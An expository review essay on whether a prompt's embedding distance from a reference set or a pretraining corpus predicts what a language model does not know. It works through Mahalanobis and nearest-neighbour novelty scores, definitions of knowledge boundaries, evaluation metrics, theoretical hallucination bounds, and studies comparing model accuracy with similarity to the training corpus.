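# Whether distance from training data tracks what a language model does not know

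## What embedding distance measures and what it means for a model to know

A large language model continues whatever text it receives, and it will follow a question with an answer whether or not it learned the relevant fact in training. When it hasn't learned the fact, it often hallucinates, meaning that it gives a fluent but false or unsupported answer as if it knew. Developers would often prefer the model to abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". To get it to abstain, they need a warning sign that is available before anyone has checked the answer. One common sign is that the prompt is unfamiliar. The model represents every prompt internally as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Developers gather the embeddings of familiar examples, called the reference set, and compute a novelty score that rises with the distance between a new prompt's embedding and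 that set. They treat a high score as a sign that the model does not know the answer.

Suppose a model is asked "In what city was Matthias Orlbeck born?", where Orlbeck is an invented stand-in for an obscure provincial organist. The question is phrased like thousands of others in any trivia dataset, but the model has very probably never learned the answer. Suppose it is then asked "Yon iron lattice thing Gustave's firm stuck up for the 1889 fair, which town's it in?" Nothing in such a dataset is phrased like this, yet the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is among the most repeated on the internet. A score that depends on how a prompt is phrased could easily let the model answer the first question and stop it from answering the second.

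### From a prompt to a distance

A model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then computes a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for every token. To compare whole prompts, researchers have to reduce these vectors to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which studied models that summarise and translate, averaged the final-layer vectors of all the input tokens and, separately, those of the output tokens. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used only the next-to-last layer's vector for the token that marks the start of the text.

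Averaging the token vectors can dilute the effect of Orlbeck's name on the question's embedding, because most of the tokens belong to the stock template and only a few to his name. The name is not lost, since each token's vector also carries some trace of its neighbours.

The usual measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance. Let h be the prompt's embedding, μ the average of the reference embeddings, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The score is

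(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Papers call this the Mahalanobis distance, although it is strictly a squared distance. As an example in two dimensions, suppose the reference embeddings centre on μ = (1, 2), with a variance of 16 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation. Prompt A at (5, 2) and prompt B at (1, 6) are both at a Euclidean distance of 4 from the centre, but A's Mahalanobis score is 4²/16 = 1 and B's is 4²/1 = 16. B is more unusual because reference examples often lie 4 units from the centre along the first axis but almost never do along the second.

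Ren and colleagues point out that half of this score, plus a constant, equals the negative logarithm of the probability density at h under a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) fitted to the reference set. The score therefore measures how improbable an embedding is as a member of that set, and has no term for whether the answer is true.

A prompt can also be improbable because it is unusual text in general. To correct for this, the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad background corpus. A negative score means that the text is closer to the reference set than to text in general, and a positive score means the opposite. Ren and colleagues used C4, a large crawl of English web pages, as the background for their summarisation model. In the toy example, suppose the background has a centre of (0, 0) and a variance of 25 along both axes. A's background distance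 is (25 + 4)/25 = 1.16, so its relative score is 1 − 1.16 = −0.16. B's relative score is 16 − 1.48 = 14.52. A third prompt, C, at (17, 2), has the same plain score as B, 16, but its relative score is only 16 − 11.72 = 4.28 because it is also far from the background.

The subtraction is awkward for studying knowledge because it raises the relative score of inputs close to ordinary web text, which is where language models learn most of their facts.

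Nearest-neighbour distance does not assume that embeddings follow a bell curve. Uppaal and colleagues scaled every embedding to length one and scored each prompt by the negative of its straight-line distance to the k-th closest reference example, −‖z − z_k‖, so higher scores mean more familiar prompts. This score can disagree with Mahalanobis distance. If the reference set consists of cookery questions in one cluster and tax questions in another, the centre μ falls in the empty space between them. A prompt at μ has a Mahalanobis distance of zero but no close neighbour.

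### Distance from what

The measured distance depends on which examples go into the reference set. "Distance from training data" suggests distance from the pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learned. Researchers rarely measure that, partly because they cannot get access to the corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year.

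Even when training data is public, its size makes embedding distance hard to measure. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool traces an answer in about four and a half seconds, but it matches exact runs of words, so it cannot measure how far an oddly phrased question lies from the nearest passage in embedding space. Storing a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token would take roughly 38 petabytes, nearly a thousand times the disk space the tool's index uses. One vector per document would fit comfortably, but it would average every fact on a page into a single point.

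So researchers use a substitute, most often a task dataset. Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to 10,000 BBC news articles for summarisation and 100,000 sentence pairs for translation. These were close substitutes, because they had trained the summariser and the translator on the same datasets. A task dataset is far less representative of what a general-purpose model was trained on. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, set aside 1,000 examples from each dataset to fit the distance scores. One of those datasets is TriviaQA, whose trivia questions average about 19 tokens, so 1,000 of them contain about 19,000 tokens. For comparison, OLMo's corpus is about 245 million times larger. A question can lie far from those 1,000 examples and still concern something that appeared hundreds of times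 in the model's training data.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or population than the reference data. Uppaal and colleagues state explicitly that their "in-distribution" refers to the downstream dataset, not to the pretraining data, as many readers will assume.

The remaining option is to build the reference set from answers known to be correct. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, had a model answer a set of training questions, graded the answers, and kept the token embeddings only of those that passed. They then computed a distance for each token of a new answer and averaged the distances. They chose this approach partly because pretraining corpora are secret and large, but also because a model would perform unevenly on its corpus, and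 poorly on some tasks, even if the corpus were available. A model may therefore not know a fact that appeared in its pretraining corpus.

Distance from a task dataset measures how unusual the text is, whereas distance from correct answers measures how much the model's internal state differs from its states when it answered correctly. The second score therefore includes information about correctness, because its examples were chosen by grading answers. If it works, that may be due more to the grading than to the distance.

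### What counts as knowing

To test whether distance tracks ignorance, we need a separate way to determine what a model does not know. The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a model can answer correctly from its parameters alone and questions it cannot. Where that line falls depends on what we accept as evidence that the model knows an answer.

The oldest test of whether a model knows a fact is a single prompt. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace this test to fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Germany is __". They observe that a model may answer Berlin to this prompt but Hamburg to "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". They ask whether knowing a fact should require the right answer under every paraphrase, or even the right answers to related questions. For example, can a model know that Lionel Messi plays for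 Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami? When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, use a generous definition, under which a fact lies inside a model's knowledge boundary if at least one wording gets the right answer with a probability above a set threshold. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on PARAREL, a collection of facts with several phrasings each. The model got 34% of the facts right with one phrasing picked at random, 55% when success under any listed phrasing counted, and 71% when an algorithm searched for the best wording. Most of the gain looks genuine, rather than a result of the search putting the answer into the prompt, because the corresponding rates on a collection of made-up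 facts were only 1.3%, 3.3% and 3.4%. The share of PARAREL facts counted as unknown to the model therefore ranges from about two thirds to less than a third, depending on the test.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) names both a strict and a generous boundary for what a model knows. Facts that the model gets right under every wording tried lie inside its outward boundary. Facts that it can get right under at least one possible wording lie inside its wider parametric boundary. The survey calls the facts between the two boundaries prompt-sensitive known knowledge. These facts are a problem for any abstention method because the model has the fact but can still give the user a wrong answer.

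Other researchers ask the same question repeatedly without changing the wording. In *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question from models that answer questions about images. They had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 5, and placed a question inside the model's knowledge boundary if the average grade reached a threshold. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the boundary by the entropy of a model's answers, which measures how much they vary. This method doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer, but it would count a model as knowing the answer even if it gave the same wrong one every time.

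Knowledge can also be defined by how a model ranks answers, whether or not it produces them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible but incorrect one, and defines the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be the probability the model assigns to the answer, or the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

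So if a model answers Berlin to one wording and Hamburg to another, whether it passes a single-prompt test depends on which wording the test uses. It passes under the generous definition of Yin and colleagues, fails under the strict one, and might do well on ranking. Each of these verdicts is valid, but a study of novelty scores has to use one criterion, and benchmarks such as that of Vashurin and colleagues use the simplest, grading one answer to one wording. That grade is the right label for deciding whether to show the user that particular answer, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

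### Familiarity and knowledge as separate properties

Any question can be classified by its distance from the reference set and by whether the model knows the answer. If a developer has the model decline every question with a novelty score above some threshold, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the reference set** | It answers correctly | It hallucinates (familiar but unknown) |
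| **Far from the reference set** | It declines needlessly (unfamiliar but known) | It declines, as it should |

Orlbeck's birthplace belongs at the top right and the tower at the bottom left. The case for distance scores rests on the other two cells, which also contain examples. Ren and colleagues trained their summariser on BBC articles, and a common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A novelty threshold would have correctly flagged that unfamiliar input. But this model had learned a narrow skill and was being used outside the domain where it learned it. A general-purpose model can lack one person's birthplace even when the question is close to its training data.

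A question's place in the table also depends on the reference set. If the set contains only trivia, an arithmetic problem is unfamiliar but known. Adding a few hundred arithmetic problems to the set moves the same question up a row, even though the model has not changed.

Distance from the training data is evidence that a model does not know an answer only to the extent that distance and ignorance are correlated. It is an open question how much a novelty score helps predict whether the model knows the answer once the kind of question is already known.

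### Grading a score

One of two statistics that recur throughout this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with novelty scores of 9 and 4, and three right ones, with scores of 6, 3 and 1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

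AUROC needs every answer to be simply right or wrong. Vashurin and colleagues object that for summaries and translations this forces researchers to pick a cut-off on some quality scale, that they have picked it arbitrarily, and that results from different papers are therefore hard to compare. They use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which also accepts graded quality. One discards answers in order of doubt, the most doubtful first, and plots the average quality of those that remain. PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always throws out the worst answer first:

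PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random).

It is the share of the best possible gain that the score achieves. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to random rejection, and a negative value is worse than random.

Of the same five answers, the share that are correct starts at 0.60. Discarding answers one at a time by novelty changes it to 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. The oracle gives 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and random discarding stays at 0.60 on average. If we approximate the areas by summing the shares, including the initial 0.60, PRR is (4.02 − 3) / (4.35 − 3), or about 0.75.

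Many studies stop the curve once half the answers have been rejected. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) does so because few applications can tolerate rejecting more than that, and *ReDAct* (2026) does so because heavy rejection inflates the quality of the remaining answers. In the toy example, stopping after two rejections lowers the PRR from 0.75 to 0.39, so PRRs from full and truncated curves are not comparable.

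The meaning of either statistic depends on what the score is used to separate. Many of the AUROCs that Uppaal and colleagues report are 1.000, but they measure how well the score tells one dataset from another, and the calculation uses no answers. Even an AUROC for detecting wrong answers can mislead when a test mixes sources. For example, a test might contain 100 trivia questions close to the reference set, of which the model gets 80 right, and 100 biomedical questions far from it, of which the model gets 20 right. A score that gives every trivia question one value and every biomedical question a higher one cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Over the pooled 200 questions, its AUROC is 0.80.

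## Why theory links distance to uncertainty, and where the link breaks

The idea that distance signals uncertainty comes from work on classifiers, models that choose a label from a fixed list. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a chatbot trained to match weather enquiries to one of a few commands. If a user asks about a tax return instead, none of the commands is right, and the chatbot's accuracy on weather messages doesn't show how it will respond.

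### Splitting a prediction in two

Call a message in-domain if it belongs to the part of the input space that supplied the training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. For an input x and a label y, the true probabilities p split into two parts:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, in-domain) × P(in-domain) + p(y | x, out-of-domain) × P(out-of-domain).

Training teaches the model only the in-domain part. However much weather data the developers collect, none of it reveals the right response to a tax question. Liu and colleagues therefore ask which prediction q has the smallest loss in the worst case, when the out-of-domain truth is whatever hurts the prediction most. They prove that, with K labels, it is

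q(y | x) = q(y | x, in-domain) × P(in-domain) + (1/K) × P(out-of-domain).

The model should rely on what it learned to the extent that the input is in-domain, and otherwise spread its probability evenly.

A small example shows why an even spread is best. Suppose the chatbot has four commands and gives one a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the truth (1 for the right command, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. If the favoured command is right, the score is 0.005, but if another one is right, it is 1.84. Giving each command 0.25 scores 0.75 whichever is right. Any other prediction gives some command less than 0.25, and scores worse than 0.75 if that command is right.

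If a message has a 95% chance of being in-domain, the blended formula gives the favoured command a probability of 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.91, close to the chatbot's original 0.94. If the chance is only 10%, the same command gets 0.32, and the chatbot would do better to ask the user to rephrase.

To use the formula, the model needs an estimate of P(in-domain), and Liu and colleagues argue that this requires a good notion of how far the input lies from the training data. They call a model distance aware if some summary u(x) of its uncertainty, such as its entropy, satisfies

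u(x) = v(d(x, training data)),

where v is a monotonic function and d is the average squared distance from x to the training inputs. They conclude that distance awareness is a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates.

The proof shows only that the even spread is optimal in the worst case. The step from "the model must estimate P(in-domain)" to "the model must measure distance" is an informal argument. The definition is also loose. With straight-line distance, the average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their centre plus a constant. Taken literally, the definition would therefore count the empty space between separate clusters as familiar, a weakness it shares with Mahalanobis distance.

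The worst case may also be too pessimistic a standard. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, acknowledges in a footnote that an even spread of probability across classes is conservative, because it assumes that the truth out-of-domain is always as far as possible from the model's prediction. For example, a classifier trained to recognise trucks should lean towards "truck" when given its first image of a pickup truck.

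Still, the approach works well in the setting that motivated it. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between labels, so an input far from all the training data can still get a confident label. Liu and colleagues limited how much each layer could distort distances, and replaced the output layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They tested this on a language model trained to sort messages among 150 services. The AUROC for spotting messages that belonged to none of the services rose from 0.897 to 0.969, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary messages.

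In that test, distance had an advantage it does not have with a general-purpose language model. An out-of-domain message, one that belongs to none of the 150 services, has no correct label, so any label the model gives it is wrong. A general-purpose model can write any answer, and it can still correctly answer an oddly worded question about the Eiffel Tower.

### Smooth functions and birthdays

The cleanest example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel specifies how similar. A common choice gives two inputs at distance d a similarity of exp(−d²/2), which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let k be the list of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, K the table of similarities among the training inputs themselves,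 and f the outputs observed there. As the lecture notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* set out, the model's best guess at the new input is kᵀK⁻¹f, and its variance with this kernel is

1 − kᵀK⁻¹k.

With a single training point, the variance at distance d from it is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0 at the point itself, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1, and 0.98 at 2.

Uncertainty about temperature should behave this way. Suppose two weather stations stand one unit apart and we want the temperature halfway between them. The variance there is 1 before any readings and 0.03 after we have both. That seems reasonable, since the temperature between two stations is usually close to both readings.

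The best guess depends on the observed outputs f, but the variance depends only on where the observations are, so we could have calculated the 0.03 before anyone read a thermometer. Suppose we replace the two stations with houses, and the temperatures with the birthdays of the people who live in them. With the same positions and kernel, the variance for the house in the middle is still 0.03. The Gaussian process would give very little uncertainty for that birthday, even though the other two birthdays provide no information about it.

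The error comes from the kernel. If birthdays are independent, the similarity between any two people should be 0, however close together they live. Then k is a list of zeros, and the variance is 1 for everyone whose birthday is not in the training data. A statistician who fitted the kernel to the birthdays would discover this, because neighbours' birthdays would not resemble each other. A plain novelty score uses the distances between embeddings without any check on whether questions that lie close together have similar answers or are equally well known.

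Most facts are harder to infer from similar examples than temperatures are, but easier than birthdays. The name Matthias Orlbeck suggests a German-speaking country, and a model could learn that from other people with similar names. That would narrow down his birthplace but still leave hundreds of towns.

The blended formula allows for this, because its in-domain part, q(y | x, in-domain), need not be confident. For the question about Orlbeck, P(in-domain) would be close to 1, and an ideal model would spread its in-domain prediction over all those towns. A developer who makes the model abstain only above some distance uses the weights in the formula but ignores the predictions they multiply.

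In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues write that distance from the training data suits safety-critical settings where inputs are likely to shift, while distance from the decision boundary suits detecting ambiguous inputs from the usual source. They add that developers can combine the two. They also discuss how surface distance can be a poor measure of difference in meaning. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence's text but may reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning unchanged.

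Even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough to identify what a model knows. "Where was Einstein born?" and "Where was Orlbeck born?" mean nearly the same thing apart from the name. A metric that put them far apart because the model knows one answer and not the other would have to contain information about what the model knows, which is what the developer wanted to learn from the distance.

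### The share of facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower bound on how often we should expect a model to fail on facts like birthdays. The bound does not depend on the model's architecture.

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. An arbitrary fact, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, cannot be worked out from other facts. A systematic fact follows from a rule. A model may never have seen the statement 572 < 120523, but it can learn from other examples how to compare numbers. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts. A model can therefore know the answer to an unfamiliar question if the answer follows from a rule it has learned. It can also fail to know the answer to a familiar kind of question when the answer is an arbitrary fact.

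Their setting is favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the world does not change. They also assume that falsehoods far outnumber facts. The crucial assumption, which they call regularity, is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. This is the opposite of the assumption behind the Gaussian process. Under regularity, an unseen statement that closely resembles the training data is no more likely to be true than one that resembles nothing in it.

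The bound relies on an old trick for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for three obscure people. Three of the ten appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about 30% of further statements from the same source would give a birthday that the corpus lacks. (A sample of ten is far too small for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks as the sample grows.)

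Now suppose the model is calibrated. In this setting that means that if one groups statements by the probability the model gives them, the model produces each group about as often as it occurs in real text. Since about 30% of real birthday statements are new, about 30% of the model's should be too. The model cannot tell which new statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 30% will be false. With probability at least 1 − δ,

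hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, n is the number of documents, and s measures how rare the truth is, with at most e⁻ˢ facts for every falsehood.

In the theorem, the facts a model saw once are used only to estimate how many it never saw. The theorem does not state that the model gets those once-seen facts wrong, and it does not cover how many times a model has to see a fact to retain it.

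The correction terms also matter. The term in s is negligible for lunches, because made-up lunches vastly outnumber real ones. But each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, which makes that term 0.82 at 99% confidence, so the inequality would guarantee nothing even if 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, closed that gap and extended the result to models that receive prompts and may reply "I don't know". They assume that the answer to each prompt is random and independent of the answers to all the others. With N training examples, of which a share S are prompts that appear exactly once with an actual answer, they prove that, with probability at least 99%,

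error rate ≥ S − 2/(number of wrong answers per prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

For S = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18.0% of the time. Some calibrated algorithm provably errs at most 20.1% of the time in that case, so the bound is nearly tight. In the controlled simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate also rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once.

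In this result, the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, which is its most important feature for novelty scores. Because there is no shift, a detector that perfectly recognised inputs from a new source would flag nothing, even though the model would get nearly one birthday in five wrong. Kalai and colleagues give a real example, using a question that was ordinary except, perhaps, for the name in it. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

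That exception suggests that a useful score would need to measure novelty fact by fact, since at that level novelty does go with ignorance. A detector that could register that a particular name had never appeared with a birthday would flag exactly the right questions. An embedding of the whole prompt is much coarser, and experiments are needed to show whether it carries enough of the relevant detail.

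Familiar inputs can also lead to errors for reasons other than arbitrary facts, and Kalai and colleagues list several. One is false statements in the training data. A question about a popular misconception may lie very close to the text from which the model learned the wrong answer. Another is a model poorly suited to the task, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. They list unfamiliar prompts separately, and these are the only cause listed here that novelty scores are designed to detect.

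Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that innovates, meaning that it tends to produce statements that are not in its training data, will with high probability hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data therefore cannot remove hallucination on its own as long as the model keeps innovating. The original bound of Kalai and Vempala, whose framework they use, had left open the possibility that it could, because under weaker assumptions that bound loses its force as the corpus grows. Das and Srivastava's proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so the result applies to arbitrary facts and not to arithmetic.

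A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be badly calibrated in their sense, so the bound would not apply to it. The bound applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, and developers can train a model to abstain afterwards. But they need a signal that separates the facts the model has learned from those it hasn't, and under these assumptions closeness to other facts cannot be that signal.

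### Close in the embedding, new in kind

The discussion so far has assumed that a new kind of input lies far from the old ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Users of a distance score want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but the score measures whether the input's embedding is far from those seen in training. An input can meet either condition without meeting the other.

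Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs, all of which it got wrong because it had no label for them. Mahalanobis distance gave almost no warning of these errors. Its AUROC for telling dogs from the familiar classes was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so training did not require it to learn one.

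Li and colleagues found the same problem, in milder form, in larger networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector could not do because it would not have the novel images in advance. Even this classifier misclassified many of them. Li and colleagues treat its remaining errors as irreducible for any method that uses those embeddings. That claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, but a Mahalanobis score uses far less information than either classifier.

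A second source of error was that only a few of an embedding's many directions help to detect any given kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of novelty to expect. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions, helped little or not at all with the more accurate networks in the study's hardest test.

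In another experiment on the link between Mahalanobis distance and probability density, they fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet embeddings, then made the fit steadily worse by pushing the covariance matrix towards one that treats all directions alike. Detection of novel images steadily improved, so a more accurate description of the reference set can make a worse detector. They argue that this is because detection depends on the ratio between an input's probability under the training distribution and its probability under some other distribution, and the second can't be inferred from the first.

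This evidence comes almost entirely from image models and concerns the detection of new distributions, so it does not directly show how well distance tracks factual knowledge. A language model has to predict text of every kind, which should push it to learn many more distinctions than a classifier with three labels, and detecting factual ignorance is a different task from detecting dogs. The one language experiment in the paper used the model's confidence, not distance, so 0.537 is not an estimate of how well distance would do on trivia questions. The explanation does seem to carry over to language models: a network's embeddings separate things when separating them helped during training, and a developer cannot assume that this includes separating "known" from "unknown".

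Some evidence comes from text, but it concerns answers rather than prompts. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, studied sentence encoders, which are separate networks trained to give similar texts similar embeddings. He found that the angles between embeddings could not separate factual errors from correct answers that shared their vocabulary and framing. "Orlbeck was born in Linz" and "Orlbeck was born in Graz" would be such a pair. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a similar limit for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Embedding similarity completely separated faithful answers from hallucinated ones on one dataset, but had a false-positive rate of 100% on HaluEval, whose hallucinations came from ChatGPT. In 87% of those hallucinations, the error was a subtle rewording or a plausible inference from the source. These results do not settle whether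 the same limit applies to prompts, because a model's internal states may hold more information than an outside encoder can extract from finished text.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a score could perfectly separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. To see how well it would detect what a model does not know, consider 1,000 questions, divided as follows.

| | Known | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
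| **Familiar** | 600 | 250 | 850 |
| **Unfamiliar** | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| **Total** | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

There are 350 × 650 = 227,500 ways to pair an unknown question with a known one. The detector correctly ranks the unknown question as more doubtful in the 100 × 600 = 60,000 pairs where only the unknown question is unfamiliar. It ranks them the wrong way round in the 250 × 50 = 12,500 pairs where only the known question is unfamiliar. In the remaining 155,000 pairs, both questions are familiar or both are unfamiliar, so the detector ties them, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC for detecting unknown questions is therefore (60,000 + 77,500)/227,500, or about 0.60, although the same detector has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar ones.

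If the model answers every question, 65% of its answers are right. If it abstains on the 150 unfamiliar questions, it gets 600 of the other 850 right, or about 71%. That is about half the gain it would get by abstaining on 150 questions it didn't know the answer to, which would raise its accuracy to 76%. But it still answers 250 questions it doesn't know the answer to, and it withholds 50 correct answers. Whether avoiding 100 wrong answers is worth losing 50 right ones depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user and how much a right one helps.

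A better detector can't help, since this one is already perfect. Detector quality also matters little here. If a cruder detector flagged only 80% of the unfamiliar questions, and also 10% of the familiar ones regardless of whether the model knew the answers, its AUROC for ignorance would be 0.57 and accuracy on the answered questions would be 69%. Replacing it with the perfect detector would raise that accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points. A distance score is graded, so it could beat the perfect detector's AUROC of 0.60 if the model were also less likely to know the answers to familiar questions that were slightly further out, but that would have to be shown separately.

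The mix of questions matters much more. In each row below, the model knows the answers to 650 of 1,000 questions and the detector is perfect.

| | Familiar, known | Unfamiliar, known | Familiar, unknown | Unfamiliar, unknown | AUROC for ignorance | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original mix** | 600 | 50 | 250 | 100 | 0.60 | 71% |
| **Ignorance mostly unfamiliar** | 600 | 50 | 50 | 300 | 0.89 | 92% |
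| **More unfamiliar questions known** | 450 | 200 | 250 | 100 | 0.49 | 64% |

The middle row resembles the weather chatbot, or a summariser trained on one newspaper, whose competence ends roughly where its training data does. The detector is excellent in this case. The bottom row could describe a general-purpose model with a small trivia dataset as its reference set. The model knows much of what looks unfamiliar, and abstaining on unfamiliar questions lowers its accuracy slightly below the 65% it would get by answering everything.

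Distance tracks what the model does not know only if the model lacks the answer more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. In the original mix, it lacks the answer to 67% of the unfamiliar questions and 29% of the familiar ones. These figures are 86% and 8% in the middle row, and 33% and 36% in the bottom row. A developer cannot calculate these percentages from embeddings, so someone has to ask the model both kinds of question and grade the answers.

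## Studies that compare questions with the training corpus

Several research groups have graded answers from models whose pretraining data is public and compared the results with that data. This is the most direct test of the claim because it uses the real pretraining corpus rather than a stand-in. The groups did not all measure the same kind of closeness, and the results depend heavily on which kind they chose.

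### Resemblance to any document

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the common assumption that a language model performs better on tasks that resemble its pretraining data, which they call the similarity hypothesis. They compared test examples with all of C4 and the Pile (an 825-gigabyte collection of mostly English text). A sentence encoder converted each document and each test example into a single embedding of 768 numbers. Comparing one example with all 365 million documents in C4 took 74 seconds.

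Yauney and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them widens. If every embedding has length one, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the most similar document is also the nearest neighbour. They recorded each example's similarity to its closest document and its average similarity to the closest 1,000.

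One study tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model pretrained on the Pile, on about 15 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of difficult tasks. It computed the rank correlation between a task's average similarity to the Pile and the model's score on it. A value of 1 would mean that the model always scored higher on the more similar task, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.08 when similarity was measured using the closest document in the Pile and 0.07 using the closest 1,000. For two models trained on C4, the values ranged from −0.26 to 0.19. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

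These results are weak evidence on their own, because 15 tasks is a small sample. A measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The ordinary linear correlations for Pythia were higher, at 0.39 and 0.41, but also not statistically significant. Tasks also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to training data.

Comparing examples within a task avoids most of that last problem. If similarity helped, the examples that Pythia got right should be closer to some document in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. Yauney and colleagues found no significant difference in any task they examined. They also tested a 3-billion-parameter T5 model further trained on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Its accuracy on an example did not correlate with the example's similarity to C4 or to the GLUE training data. The GLUE result is relevant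 here because the reference set for a novelty score usually comes from a task dataset like GLUE.

A better measure of similarity might have given a different result, but it is not obvious which measure would be better. Yauney and colleagues also tried MAUVE, which compares the overall distributions of two sets of embeddings. Across the BIG-bench tasks, MAUVE and closest-document similarity, computed with the same encoder, had a correlation of −0.48 on C4 and −0.38 on the Pile. Neither correlation is significant, but two measures of the same thing ought to have a strong positive correlation, so "distance from the training data" does not seem to be a single quantity, even with the corpus and encoder fixed.

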